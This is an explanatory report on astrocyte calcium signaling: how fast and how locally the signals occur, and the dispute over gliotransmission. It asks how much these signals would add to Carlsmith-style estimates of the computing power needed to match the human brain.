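# Counting astrocyte signaling in estimates of the brain's computing power

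## Astrocytes, synapses and the computing cost in question

Astrocytes are star-shaped brain cells that are not neurons. Their fine branches surround blood vessels and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Biologists long regarded them as support cells that nourish neurons and clear away used chemicals. Since about 1990, experiments have suggested that astrocytes also respond to the signals between neurons and may alter them. That possibility matters for estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which usually count neurons and synapses but include little or nothing for astrocytes.

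### Neurons, synapses and calcium

The human brain holds about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. A neuron keeps a voltage difference across its membrane, and signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical impulse that travels down a long fiber (the axon) to its many endings. The spike opens channels there that let in calcium ions. The calcium can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical such as glutamate, which drifts across a gap of about 20 nanometers and binds to receptors on the next neuron, shifting that neuron's voltage. Modelers usually represent a synapse by one number, the synaptic weight, which is how far one arriving spike moves the receiving neuron's voltage. Most models of learning work by changing these weights.

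Astrocytes do not fire spikes, because they lack the voltage-gated channels that a spike needs (Goenaga, Araque and colleagues, 2023, *Calcium signaling in astrocytes and gliotransmitter release*). Instead, the calcium concentration inside an active astrocyte changes. When neurotransmitter from a nearby synapse binds to receptors on the astrocyte, calcium rises for a while in part or all of the cell. This rise is called a calcium event, and one that spreads through the cell or into neighboring astrocytes is called a calcium wave.

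Calcium signals are internal to the astrocyte, so they can affect a neuron only if the astrocyte changes something outside itself. It might release a substance that acts on neurons, such as glutamate, D-serine or ATP (which also carries energy within cells). These substances are called gliotransmitters, after glia, a group of non-neuronal brain cells that includes astrocytes. Their calcium-dependent release is called gliotransmission. The astrocyte might also alter its maintenance work, such as clearing released glutamate. Goenaga and colleagues attribute about 80% of this clearance to astrocytes, so a change in its rate could affect a synapse even if the astrocyte released nothing.

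Goenaga and colleagues cite an estimate that a single astrocyte in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, occupies about 66,000 cubic micrometers of tissue and touches more than 140,000 synapses. A typical neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. Neighboring astrocytes in that region overlap very little, so they divide the tissue into something like tiles.

### The tripartite synapse

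The case for astrocytes as signaling cells began with cell cultures. In 1990 Cornell-Bell and colleagues loaded cultured hippocampal astrocytes with a dye that glows in the presence of calcium, then added glutamate. Calcium inside the cells rose promptly and oscillated. Two kinds of glutamate receptor seemed to be involved, one releasing calcium from stores within the cell and the other letting it in through the surface membrane. The rise often traveled along the cell as a wave, and in continuous layers of astrocytes it passed from one cell to the next. The team suggested that astrocyte networks might form a long-range signaling system in the brain. Other groups later observed calcium responses in astrocytes in brain slices and then in awake animals during sensory stimulation, according to the review *Photonics tools begin to clarify astrocyte calcium transients* (2022).

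These waves showed that astrocytes could respond to a neurotransmitter. In 1994, Parpura and colleagues found evidence that astrocytes could also signal to neurons, as the historical review *Astrocytes revisited* describes. They raised calcium in astrocytes from the visual cortex using bradykinin (a small signaling peptide), mechanical stimulation or light, and each time calcium also rose in neighboring neurons. Two controls suggested that glutamate from the astrocytes caused the neurons' response. A drug that blocks glutamate receptors abolished the neurons' response to bradykinin but left the astrocytes' response intact, and neurons without astrocytes beside them did not respond to bradykinin. The experiment showed that astrocytes can signal to neurons in this way, but it could not show that they do so in a living brain, where the cells have a different shape and are not stimulated with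 added bradykinin.

Araque and colleagues (1999), in *Tripartite synapses*, gave the idea its name. In the classical picture a synapse has two working parts, the sending neuron and the receiving neuron. The new picture added the astrocyte around them as a third. Noriega-Prieto and Araque (2021), in *Sensing and Regulating Synaptic Activity by Astrocytes at Tripartite Synapse*, describe the loop that the name stands for:

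1. The sending neuron releases neurotransmitter, and some of it reaches receptors on the astrocyte.
2. Calcium rises inside the astrocyte.
3. The astrocyte releases gliotransmitters.
4. The gliotransmitters bind to receptors on the neurons and strengthen or weaken transmission, sometimes at a different synapse from the one that started the process.

Araque co-authored both the 2021 and 2023 reviews, so both accounts come from a proponent. The third step is the contested one. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* (2012) reports that several findings have cast doubt on gliotransmission in healthy tissue.

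### Why forecasters wanted a number for the brain

Early forecasters of artificial intelligence, notably Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, asked when computer hardware would equal the human brain. Hardware does nothing without the right software, which is the standard objection to this approach. But machine learning developers obtain software largely by training a system, which means running it a great many times. An estimate of the computing power needed to run something as capable as a brain therefore helps to estimate how much would be needed to train it, and when somebody might have enough to try.

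Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted an estimate of the brain's computing power for its work on the timing of advanced AI. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the long report that resulted, and it drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. It uses the floating-point operation (FLOP) as its unit. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Large numbers are written in shorthand, so 1e15 is 1 followed by 15 zeros. For scale, the V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs roughly 1e14 FLOP/s.

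Carlsmith was looking for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, rather than the smallest possible number. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge as a guide. Counting its bricks shows how many will suffice, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith's mechanistic method is the approach that bears on astrocytes. It estimates how many FLOP/s a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance on tasks. Because "enough detail" could extend down to single molecules, Carlsmith counts a process inside a cell only if it affects the signals that cell sends to other cells. The same test applies to an astrocyte's calcium, so a model could leave it out if it changed nothing outside the cell.

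The budget then has three parts:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signaling + learning + other signaling mechanisms

The baseline budget consists of standard neuron signaling and learning. Astrocytes belong under other signaling mechanisms, a category that also includes slow-acting peptides and direct electrical connections between cells. The astrocyte term is the FLOP/s that astrocytes add to the baseline.

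### Deriving the baseline

The basic unit in Carlsmith's estimate is a spike through a synapse, meaning one nerve impulse arriving at one synapse. Carlsmith multiplies the number of these per second by the FLOP that each one requires.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
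| FLOP for each spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The synapse count comes from rounding the number of neurons to 100 billion and giving each one 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. The average firing rate is low because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would consume more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second. Some earlier estimates assumed 100, a rate that individual neurons can exceed.

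The low estimate is one FLOP per spike. A spike either arrives or does not, so its immediate effect amounts to adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, a single operation. Higher estimates allow for more complex synapses. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate included 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect builds and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith went up to 100 to cover anything else the simple model leaves out.

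The compute needed for learning falls in the same range. Simple rules that adjust a weight based on the activity of the two neurons it connects take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per adjustment. Gradient descent, the method used to train most modern AI, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network.

The remaining computation is determining whether each neuron fires, which a model may have to recompute many times a second even when nothing happens. Carlsmith estimates the compute required by three models, assuming 1e11 neurons. A simple artificial neuron updated every 10 milliseconds needs 100 FLOP/s, or 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the separate ion currents across the membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17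 FLOP/s for the brain. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but these totals span the same range as those for synapses because the models update each neuron much more often than a spike reaches a typical synapse.

Adding three components of this size would give 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith drops the 3 as false precision and uses a range of 1e13 to 1e17, with a best-guess median near 1e15. The median is a judgment informed by the arithmetic, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the choices of "low" and "high" are unprincipled.

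Carlsmith treats synapses as event-driven, so the model does a calculation only when a spike arrives. Most neuron models are clock-driven and recompute their variables at every time step, whether or not anything has happened. If Carlsmith had also updated the synapses 1,000 times per second, they would have required at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per step. The number of updates per second can therefore affect the estimate more than almost anything else. An astrocyte's calcium level keeps changing between spikes, so a clock-driven model is the obvious choice for it, and the computation required depends heavily on how infrequently the model can be updated.

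### Importance and cost

Whether astrocytes affect what the brain does is a separate question from whether modeling them would add noticeably to the baseline estimate of computing power. Carlsmith asks only the second question about glia and the other extra mechanisms, and guesses that glia would not add substantially to the total. He credits Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, with stressing the distinction.

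A signal can add little to the computation a simulation needs and still have a large effect on the simulated behavior. Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer simulates 1,000 people in an office building and updates each person's movements ten times a second at 100 FLOP per update. This takes 1,000 × 10 × 100 = 1e6 FLOP/s. Adding a fire alarm, represented by a single on-or-off value, requires one extra operation per update, or 1e4 FLOP/s in all. That increases the computation by only 1%, but without the alarm the simulated people would stay at their desks during a fire.

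The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same point to Carlsmith about signals that the brain broadcasts to large groups of cells, saying that they may be very important to how a model works but add little computation. The reverse may be true of the weak electric fields that active neurons produce, which could slightly affect nearby neurons. Carlsmith found little evidence that these fields matter to the brain's performance, but calculating them throughout the tissue could plausibly take a great many operations.

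So strong evidence that astrocytes shape behavior would not, by itself, justify a large astrocyte term. Its size depends on a product:

Astrocyte term = separately modeled values × updates per second × FLOP per update

Estimates could differ widely on the first factor alone. A rat hippocampal astrocyte needs one variable if a single calcium value can represent the whole cell, but more than 140,000 if every contact with a synapse needs its own value. How much the astrocyte term matters also depends on the baseline. Against the central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, an astrocyte term of 1e13 FLOP/s would add 1%, a term of 1e15 would double the total, and a term of 1e17 would reduce neurons to about 1% of the total.

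Estimating how much computing power astrocyte signaling requires starts with the duration of calcium events, which limits how slowly a model can update them. The next step is to examine the evidence that these events affect synapses, and through them circuits and behavior. That evidence has to support a choice of role, since an astrocyte that adjusts a whole neighborhood of synapses needs a different model from one that responds to each synapse separately. One can then pick a model, count its operations for a single cell and multiply by the number of astrocytes in a human brain. The last step is to check the total by changing the assumptions most likely to inflate it and comparing it with the energy astrocytes use and with earlier estimates.

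## How astrocyte calcium signals arise and how fast they are

An astrocyte at rest has very little free calcium in its cytosol, the fluid inside the cell. Much more lies outside the cell and in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membrane tubes and sacs that stores calcium. A calcium event begins when channels in the outer membrane or the membrane of the endoplasmic reticulum open and calcium flows into the cytosol. It ends once pumps have moved the calcium back out. The channels and calcium stores differ from one part of the cell to another, which is one reason published response times range from about a tenth of a second to more than ten seconds.

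### The main pathway

Most large events, particularly those in the cell body and thick branches, follow a route that Goenaga and colleagues describe in detail:

1. A neurotransmitter such as glutamate binds to a G-protein-coupled receptor on the astrocyte's surface. This type of receptor is not a channel. It changes shape and activates a G protein on the inner side of the membrane.
2. The G protein switches on an enzyme, phospholipase C, which cuts a lipid in the membrane and frees a small molecule called IP3 (inositol trisphosphate).
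3. IP3 diffuses to the endoplasmic reticulum and binds to IP3 receptors, which are calcium channels. Astrocytes are especially rich in the type called IP3R2.
4. The channels open and stored calcium flows into the cytosol.
5. Pumps remove the calcium. Some return it to the store and others push it out through the surface membrane. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the cell's energy, can also take some up.

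IP3 receptors respond to calcium as well as to IP3, so calcium released through one cluster of receptors helps open the next, and a small event can grow or travel. If the next cluster is too far away, the calcium becomes too dilute to open it and the event stays local.

This route is slower than signaling at a synapse between neurons, where the transmitter opens an ion channel directly, within about a millisecond. In the astrocyte, an enzyme must first make a messenger molecule, which then has to reach the calcium store.

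Astrocyte calcium also reflects more than nearby excitation. GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, makes neurons less likely to fire but can raise calcium in astrocytes, as glutamate does. Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine, which spread through the tissue and reach many cells at once, can set off calcium events too.

### Calcium from other sources

Mice that lack IP3R2 later became the main test of whether astrocyte calcium matters. Their astrocytes show no calcium events in the cell bodies. Events still occur in the branches, though less often, so some of the calcium there must come by another route.

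Some of the calcium enters from outside the cell. Certain channels in the surface membrane open when glutamate, ATP or acetylcholine binds to them, and a channel called TRPA1 helps maintain the resting calcium level. Calcium can also enter when the astrocyte clears glutamate. The transporters that bring glutamate into the cell also bring in sodium, and the extra sodium can cause the sodium/calcium exchanger to move sodium out and calcium in. Mitochondria also release stored calcium when a pore in their membrane opens briefly, as it sometimes does.

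The review *Extracellular Calcium Influx Pathways in Astrocyte Calcium Microdomain Physiology* notes that local calcium events in astrocytes vary in size and duration and occur even without synaptic activity nearby. Goenaga and colleagues suggest that chance openings in several pathways at once may start them.

In *Three-dimensional Ca2+ imaging advances understanding of astrocyte biology*, Bindocci, Savtchouk and colleagues (2017) measured how much astrocyte calcium activity depends on neurons firing. They applied tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks spikes, to slices of mouse hippocampus. Activity in the astrocytes' branches fell by 44% on average. About half the branches were strongly sensitive to the toxin, and the rest were partly sensitive or insensitive. The proportion may be different in an intact brain, because cutting a slice severs many of the axons that normally deliver spikes.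 Still, a model that changed an astrocyte's calcium only when a spike arrived would leave out much of this activity.

### Most activity is in the branches

The calcium-sensitive dyes used in early studies showed the cell body and thick branches best. Newer indicators are fluorescent proteins that the cell makes from an added gene, and they fill the fine branches too. Shigetomi and colleagues used them in *Imaging calcium microdomains within entire astrocyte territories* (2013) and found unexpectedly many separate microdomains in brain slices from adult mice.

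A microscope normally records one thin plane at a time, but an astrocyte is a spongy ball about 50 micrometers across, so a single plane can be badly misleading. Bindocci and colleagues scanned 28 planes every half second, enough to cover most or all of a cell. One event they reconstructed ran through two branches, the cell body, and some of the finer branches around them. Even the best single plane would have shown it as three unconnected events and missed the second branch.

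Bindocci and colleagues found activity scattered throughout the astrocyte in both slices and awake mice, but most events were confined to a small part of the cell. The branches and the end-feet (the branch endings that wrap blood vessels) were often active, while the cell body rarely was. In hippocampal slices, the team recorded 567 events in the thicker branches, 65 in end-feet and 34 in cell bodies, counting an event once in each region it entered.

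The finest branches, too thin for the microscope to resolve individually, accounted for about 80% of astrocyte calcium activity in living animals, according to Goenaga and colleagues. Their share is this large mainly because they make up 75% of the cell's volume. Per unit volume, they are only about a third more active than the rest of the cell ((80/75) ÷ (20/25) = 1.33).

Events lasted an average of 2.6 seconds in the thicker branches and 5.1 seconds in cell bodies, measured as the time the signal spent above half its peak. Calcium took 2.6 seconds to rise from 10% to 90% of its peak in a branch and 4.5 seconds in a cell body, and it took nearly twice as long to fall.

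These rise and fall times limit how often such events can happen in one place. An event lasts 2.6 + 4.3 = 6.9 seconds in a branch and 4.5 + 8.2 = 12.7 seconds in a cell body. If each event finishes before the next begins, a spot on a branch can have at most about nine a minute and a cell body fewer than five. Actual rates are harder to state because the count depends on the indicator, the imaging speed and how the analyst divides up the cell.

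At two scans per second, an event shorter than a second appears in only one or two images and is easy to miss. When Bindocci and colleagues scanned smaller volumes ten times a second, they found many more brief, small events. They classed an event as fast if it lasted less than 1.5 seconds, and most of the 216 events they recorded in eight branches were fast. Most fast events covered only one or two 3-micrometer segments of a branch. End-feet also had many fast events, which often filled only a fraction of the end-foot. The averages of 2.6 and 5.1 seconds come from the slower scans, so they describe the events that those scans could detect.

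### How soon astrocytes respond to neurons

A calcium event that lasts for seconds can still begin quickly, so the delay before calcium rises has to be measured separately. In *Cortical Circuit Activity Evokes Rapid Astrocyte Calcium Signals*, Stobart, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) measured this delay in awake mice. They gave neurons and astrocytes calcium indicators of different colors and recorded both while moving the animals' whiskers. Some regions in the astrocytes' branches and end-feet responded about 120 milliseconds after the neurons. Earlier studies had reported delays of seconds, which persuaded many researchers that astrocytes were too slow to take part in the brain's rapid processing.

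ZNZ News' *Fast signaling stars of the brain*, an account from Zurich's neuroscience center, reports that about 8% of all the microdomains in the experiment responded promptly. This figure concerns how soon a region responds, whereas the fast events that Bindocci and colleagues counted were fast in that they were brief. The two results do not conflict, because a brief event can start late.

Stobart's team found the same fast responses in mice without IP3R2. Blocking acetylcholine, serotonin and noradrenaline did not affect them either, which suggests that they come from activity at nearby synapses rather than from a signal broadcast across the region. A natural explanation is that calcium enters through channels. *Astroglial NMDA receptor signaling mediates fast calcium microdomains* (Ahmadpour, 2022) provides some support for this. The NMDA receptor is a glutamate receptor that is also a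 calcium channel, and reducing the number of these receptors on astrocytes in awake mice reduced the number of both fast and delayed microdomains, so the receptor's role is not limited to fast responses.

Researchers went on disagreeing about speed after ZNZ News reported that the result had settled the debate. *A spatial threshold for astrocyte calcium surge* argues that local events spread to the whole cell once they cover enough of its branches. It reported average delays after sensory stimulation of 11 seconds in the branches and 13 seconds in the cell body. Its peer reviewers did not believe that these were true physiological delays. They pointed out that even the early studies of anesthetized mice, with cruder imaging, had found shorter delays, and they cited Stobart's much faster responses.

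Researchers also disagree about how much neuronal activity an astrocyte needs before it responds. *Studying Axon-Astrocyte Functional Interactions by 3D Two-Photon Ca2+ Imaging* (Savtchouk, Carriero and Volterra, 2018) reports that some groups see a response to one spike and others only after repeated stimulation. *Astrocytes Are Endogenous Regulators of Basal Transmission at Central Synapses* (Panatier, Vallée and colleagues, 2011) reports that astrocytes in the hippocampus detect the transmitter released by single spikes. The responses in such experiments are small and local. In hippocampal slices, sparse spikes can raise calcium along about 12 micrometers of a branch, and the transmitter that a synapse occasionally releases without a spike can raise it along about 4 micrometers.

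Bindocci and colleagues offer a good reason why other groups might miss such responses. They stimulated axons in slices with one to five weak pulses every 20 seconds, which normally activates very few synapses. Only about 0.5% of the astrocyte's volume responded reliably. When they measured only the responsive parts, tetrodotoxin, which blocks spikes, abolished the response. When they averaged over the whole cell, the toxin had no apparent effect, because ongoing activity elsewhere masked the small response. They call this the dilution problem. Less sensitive indicators make it worse because they tend to miss small and brief events.

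The evidence favors a real but uncommon fast response. A study that averages over a cell will mostly record slow events, which are the majority, so its long delays do not rule out quick responses in a few small regions. The long delays are also real for the slow signals. López-Hidalgo, Kellner and Schummers (2017), in *Astrocyte Calcium Responses to Sensory Input*, warn that the quantitative relationship between neuronal activity and astrocyte calcium has been difficult to define.

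### Leaflets that join several synapses

The parts of an astrocyte closest to synapses, called leaflets, are the hardest to see because they are no more than about 250 nanometers across, roughly the limit of ordinary light microscopy. For years anatomists thought leaflets were too thin to hold a calcium store. *Astrocytic Coverage of Dendritic Spines, Dendritic Shafts, and Axonal Boutons*, an electron microscopy study from 2018, describes the leaflets around hippocampal synapses as free of calcium stores and concludes that they cannot signal by releasing stored calcium. If so, any calcium event in a leaflet would have to start with calcium from outside.

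However, *Astrocytes functionally integrate multiple synapses via specialized leaflet domains* (Benoit, Hristovska and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-dimensional electron microscopy revealed tiny sacs of endoplasmic reticulum with IP3 receptors inside the leaflets. Fast imaging also detected calcium events there when synapses were active. These events depended on IP3R1, a relative of IP3R2. The commentary *Astrocytes* (2025) proposes that this explains the activity that persists in mice without IP3R2. In this account, IP3R1 produces quick local events in the leaflets, while IP3R2 produces slower ones across the cell. IP3R1 probably does not account for all of the remaining activity, because there is evidence that calcium also enters through channels.

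Benoit's team also found that leaflets wrapped 90% of synapses in clusters and only 10% individually. Many leaflets connect to their neighbors through gap junctions, channels that join the cytosol on either side, so several leaflets can form one continuous domain. Calcium events often began at separate points within a domain and merged into a larger, longer event. By imaging axons and leaflets together, the team showed that these merged events combined input from different neurons.

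The number of synapses that share a leaflet is less certain. Inserm, the French medical research institute that took part in the study, describes dozens of synapses around one leaflet and signals from about ten or more neurons in its press release *Astrocytes, the unexpected conductors of brain networks*. The review *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* (Yamamoto and Takano, 2025) gives a figure of up to ten synapses. It also describes a slightly different structure, a string of swellings 300 to 400 nanometers wide with narrow necks between them. The necks slow diffusion, so calcium can rise in one swelling without rising in its neighbors. According to the review, these events last hundreds of milliseconds to seconds.

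The evidence on leaflets is recent and has limits. Electron microscopy needs preserved tissue, so it can show where the calcium stores are but not what they do. To identify the source of the calcium, the researchers used mice whose astrocytes lacked all three types of IP3 receptor. According to the commentary, such cells may compensate in ways that change their behavior. The finding that leaflets pool several inputs is better supported than any particular number of inputs.

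### Signals that reach the whole cell

Local calcium events sometimes spread through the whole astrocyte. Bindocci and colleagues occasionally saw this in awake mice. Recording ten times a second, they found that calcium rose first in several unconnected patches of fine branches, then in the thicker branches, and last in the cell body. The signal did not sweep across the cell from one side to the other.

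Rupprecht, Duss and colleagues saw the same inward progression when they recorded astrocytes and neurons together in the hippocampus of mice running on a treadmill (*Centripetal integration of past events in hippocampal astrocytes regulated by locus coeruleus*, 2024). Calcium rose in the astrocytes' outermost branches about 2.5 seconds after the neurons fired, and in the innermost parts of the cell after about 9 seconds. If the outer branches lie some 25 micrometers from the center, the signal covers that distance in about 6.5 seconds, a speed of about 4 micrometers per second.

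Some events faded before reaching the cell body, but only when the mouse's pupils were small, a sign of low arousal. An event was also more likely to fade if calcium had been high during the previous 20 seconds, perhaps because earlier events had partly emptied the stores. At very high arousal, the cell body stayed active for tens of seconds after the branches had gone quiet.

Arousal seems to act through the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem that releases noradrenaline throughout much of the brain. When Rupprecht's team stimulated it with light, calcium traveled inward as it did during natural behavior. Under anesthesia, which reduces noradrenaline release, the large shared events disappeared, although the neurons' average firing rate fell only from 0.14 to 0.09 spikes per second. A drug that blocks noradrenaline receptors also weakened astrocyte signals. This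 result is harder to interpret than the stimulation result because the drug made the mice move less, and movement normally goes with astrocyte activity.

Calcium signals in most of the astrocytes in view rose and fell together. The correlation between pairs was typically 0.72 (1 would mean identical patterns), and it dropped only slightly with distance. Rupprecht and colleagues reproduced much of this shared signal with a leaky integrator, a running total that steadily drains away. When the input was the neurons' average firing rate, the best fit had a time constant of 6.8 seconds, so about 63% of the effect of past firing drains away in that time. The time constant was 5.6 seconds for paw movement and 2.8 seconds for pupil size. The shared signal therefore reflects activity over the past several seconds, not just the latest spikes.

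Calcium signals can also spread between cells in waves, as they did in the early cultures. In 1997, Eric Newman and Kathleen Zahs measured these waves at about 23 micrometers per second in rat retinal tissue that kept its natural structure. At that speed, a wave takes about 2.2 seconds to cross an astrocyte 50 micrometers wide.

Waves set off by an experimenter do not show how often the healthy brain produces them. Hirase, Qian and colleagues (2004), in *Calcium Dynamics of Cortical Astrocytic Networks In Vivo*, looked at spontaneous activity in anesthetized rats instead. Events in single cells resembled those in dishes and slices, and neighboring astrocytes became more coordinated when neurons fired more. In *Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes*, brief doses of glutamate or GABA to a small part of one astrocyte changed calcium activity well beyond that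 cell, over a period of minutes. This is the slowest response among the main measurements:

| Signal | Where observed | Timing | Size or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response to whisker movement (Stobart and colleagues) | Awake mice, cortex | Starts about 0.12 s after neurons | About 8% of microdomains |
| Brief branch event (Bindocci and colleagues) | Mouse slices | Lasts under 1.5 s | Mostly 1 or 2 segments of 3 µm; the majority at 10 scans per second |
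| Longer branch event (Bindocci) | Mouse slices | Lasts 2.6 s on average | 48 cubic µm |
| End-foot event (Bindocci) | Mouse slices | Lasts 2.9 s on average | 91 cubic µm |
| Cell-body event (Bindocci) | Mouse slices | Lasts 5.1 s on average | 479 cubic µm; about 5% of events tallied |
| Inward-moving event (Rupprecht and colleagues) | Awake mice, hippocampus | 2.5 s after neurons in outer branches, 9 s at the center | Up to the whole cell, usually in many cells together |
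| Wave between cells (Newman and Zahs) | Rat retina | About 23 µm per second | Many cells |
| Network response (*Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes*) | Slices and living mice | Continues for minutes | Beyond the stimulated cell |

### The fastest change and the smallest region

The fastest astrocyte calcium changes worth including in an estimate of computing power take about a tenth of a second. The main support for this figure is the 120-millisecond delay that Stobart and colleagues found, because a model with much longer time steps could not time such a response correctly. Events that last a few hundred milliseconds support a similar figure. Faster changes may exist but go undetected at ten scans per second. Most of the measured activity is far slower, and an estimate that covered only the shared signal in Rupprecht's recordings could use steps of about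 a second.

The smallest region with good evidence of its own calcium events is a leaflet or a small group of connected leaflets, less than half a micrometer thick and serving perhaps ten synapses. One astrocyte in the rat hippocampus touches about 140,000 synapses. If 90% of them share leaflets in groups of ten and the other 10% have one leaflet each, the cell would contain roughly 12,600 + 14,000, or about 27,000, such regions. Gap junctions would lower this number by joining leaflets, and so would larger groups of synapses.

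The axon experiments by Bindocci and colleagues suggest a much lower figure. If each independent region took up 0.5% of the astrocyte's volume, there would be only 200 regions, although that 0.5% may have consisted of several smaller spots. The leaflet anatomy doesn't support counting one region per synapse, which would give 140,000, because most synapses share their leaflet with others.

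## Does calcium make astrocytes release transmitters onto synapses?

In the tripartite synapse model, synaptic activity raises calcium in astrocytes, the calcium makes them release transmitters, and the transmitters change the synapse. An experiment can support one of these steps without testing the others. Almost nobody doubts that neurons can raise astrocyte calcium. Researchers have long disputed whether the calcium then causes release in a healthy brain, and whether astrocytes release enough transmitter to matter.

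The *Journal of Neuroscience* published both sides of the debate together in January 2018. Fiacco and McCarthy (2018), in *Multiple Lines of Evidence Indicate That Gliotransmission Does Not Occur under Physiological Conditions*, accept that experimenters can make astrocytes release transmitters, but attribute this to the methods. In the supporting experiments, researchers had prodded the cells, forced large voltage changes on them, freed calcium or IP3 inside them, soaked up their calcium with a chemical, or bathed the whole tissue in drugs. When researchers used more natural methods that acted only on astrocytes, they found no effect. Savtchouk and Volterra, in *Gliotransmission*, answer that skeptics generalized to the whole brain from negative experiments that each tested one calcium source or one form of plasticity. They also object that the skeptics demand a response within milliseconds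 at every synapse, although proponents had described a process lasting from hundreds of milliseconds to minutes.

Both pairs were partly defending their own data, because Fiacco and McCarthy had run the main negative experiments and Volterra's laboratory had run many of the positive ones.

Much of the evidence concerns long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after a burst of intense activity. Neuroscientists study LTP as a likely basis of learning. They usually use slices of rodent hippocampus, in which axons from neurons in one area (CA3) excite neurons in the next (CA1).

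### From synaptic activity to astrocyte calcium

Skeptics object mainly that this link is too slow. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes*, a review from Fiacco's laboratory, reports that in hippocampal slices the earliest astrocyte response came an average of 8 seconds after rapid stimulation (50 pulses a second) began. A transmitter released that late could not affect the signals that triggered it. The slices were at room temperature, which slows enzymes, and some regions react much sooner, as the 120-millisecond responses in awake mice show. Even so, most astrocyte calcium responses occur too late to help process an individual spike.

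Researchers also disagreed about which receptor detects the synapse's activity. Early work suggested it was mGluR5, a G-protein-coupled receptor for glutamate. In 2013 Sun and colleagues reported that this receptor almost disappears from astrocytes as mice mature, and that drugs which activate it do not raise calcium in adult cell bodies. Many readers concluded that gliotransmission happens only during development. Savtchouk and Volterra question this because cell bodies account for no more than 3% of an adult astrocyte's calcium activity, and because another group saw strong responses in adult mice at a drug concentration 10 to 50 times lower. Adult astrocytes also have receptors for acetylcholine, for ATP and its relatives, and for endocannabinoids (signaling lipids that neurons make), so neurons could still raise astrocyte calcium without mGluR5.

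### Adding and removing astrocyte calcium

Testing whether calcium causes release requires changing calcium levels in astrocytes without affecting neurons. Ordinary drugs do this poorly because astrocytes and neurons share many receptors. DHPG, a drug often used to stimulate astrocytes, also raises calcium in neurons, shifts their voltage and strengthens their response to glutamate, as Li, Agulhon and colleagues (2013) explain in *New tools for investigating astrocyte-to-neuron communication*.

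In 2007, Fiacco, McCarthy and colleagues got around the problem by breeding mice whose astrocytes made MrgA1, a receptor normally found in pain-sensing neurons. Nothing in the brain activates MrgA1, and the peptide that does activate it doesn't affect the brain's own G-protein-coupled receptors of that class. When the team added the peptide to hippocampal slices, calcium rose through most of the astrocytes' thicker parts and stayed high for minutes, but the excitatory signals reaching nearby neurons did not change. In 2010, Agulhon, Fiacco and McCarthy found that LTP did not change either.

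The same group also studied mice without IP3R2, which had almost no astrocyte calcium events (Petravicz et al., 2008). Synaptic transmission in these mice was normal, and Agulhon's team later found normal short-term and long-term plasticity. The two experiments were persuasive together because neither increasing nor removing astrocyte calcium had made a difference.

Savtchouk and Volterra reply that the MrgA1 experiment produced the wrong kind of signal. Natural calcium signals in astrocytes are mostly brief and scattered, but the experiment produced one long rise. In earlier work, astrocytes had released transmitter repeatedly when their calcium oscillated but only once when it stayed high. A skeptic can answer that a long rise should at least drown out the natural signals, and so still alter the synapses. Savtchouk and Volterra respond that nobody knows whether it did, because the dyes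 used in 2007 could not show calcium in the finest branches.

In their printed response, Fiacco and McCarthy make the better point that the experiments supporting gliotransmission used equally crude stimuli. If a crude stimulus caused release in those experiments, crudeness cannot explain why nothing happened in the MrgA1 mice. A difference between brain regions or between individual astrocytes might explain it.

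The case against the IP3R2 experiments is stronger. Petravicz's team looked at cell bodies and thick branches, and so missed the events that persist in the fine branches without the receptor. Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) recorded those events, and both sides cite their study. Savtchouk and Volterra take it to show that the local events near synapses are largely independent of IP3R2. Fiacco and McCarthy stress how much activity disappears when the receptor is removed. They describe the remaining events as similar in timing and extent but fewer and weaker, and probably produced by mitochondria. They see no reason why these events should be the ones that control release.

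*Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways* raises the related objection that neuronal activity does not regulate the calcium events that remain without IP3R2, so those events could not carry messages from synapses. Stobart's whisker experiments and the leaflet recordings contradict this, because in both, neurons raised astrocyte calcium by routes other than IP3R2. A calcium signal near the synapse could therefore have caused transmitter release in the mice that Agulhon's team used to rule it out.

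The null result still shows that the standard form of LTP between CA3 and CA1 does not depend on the large, slow calcium events that IP3R2 produces.

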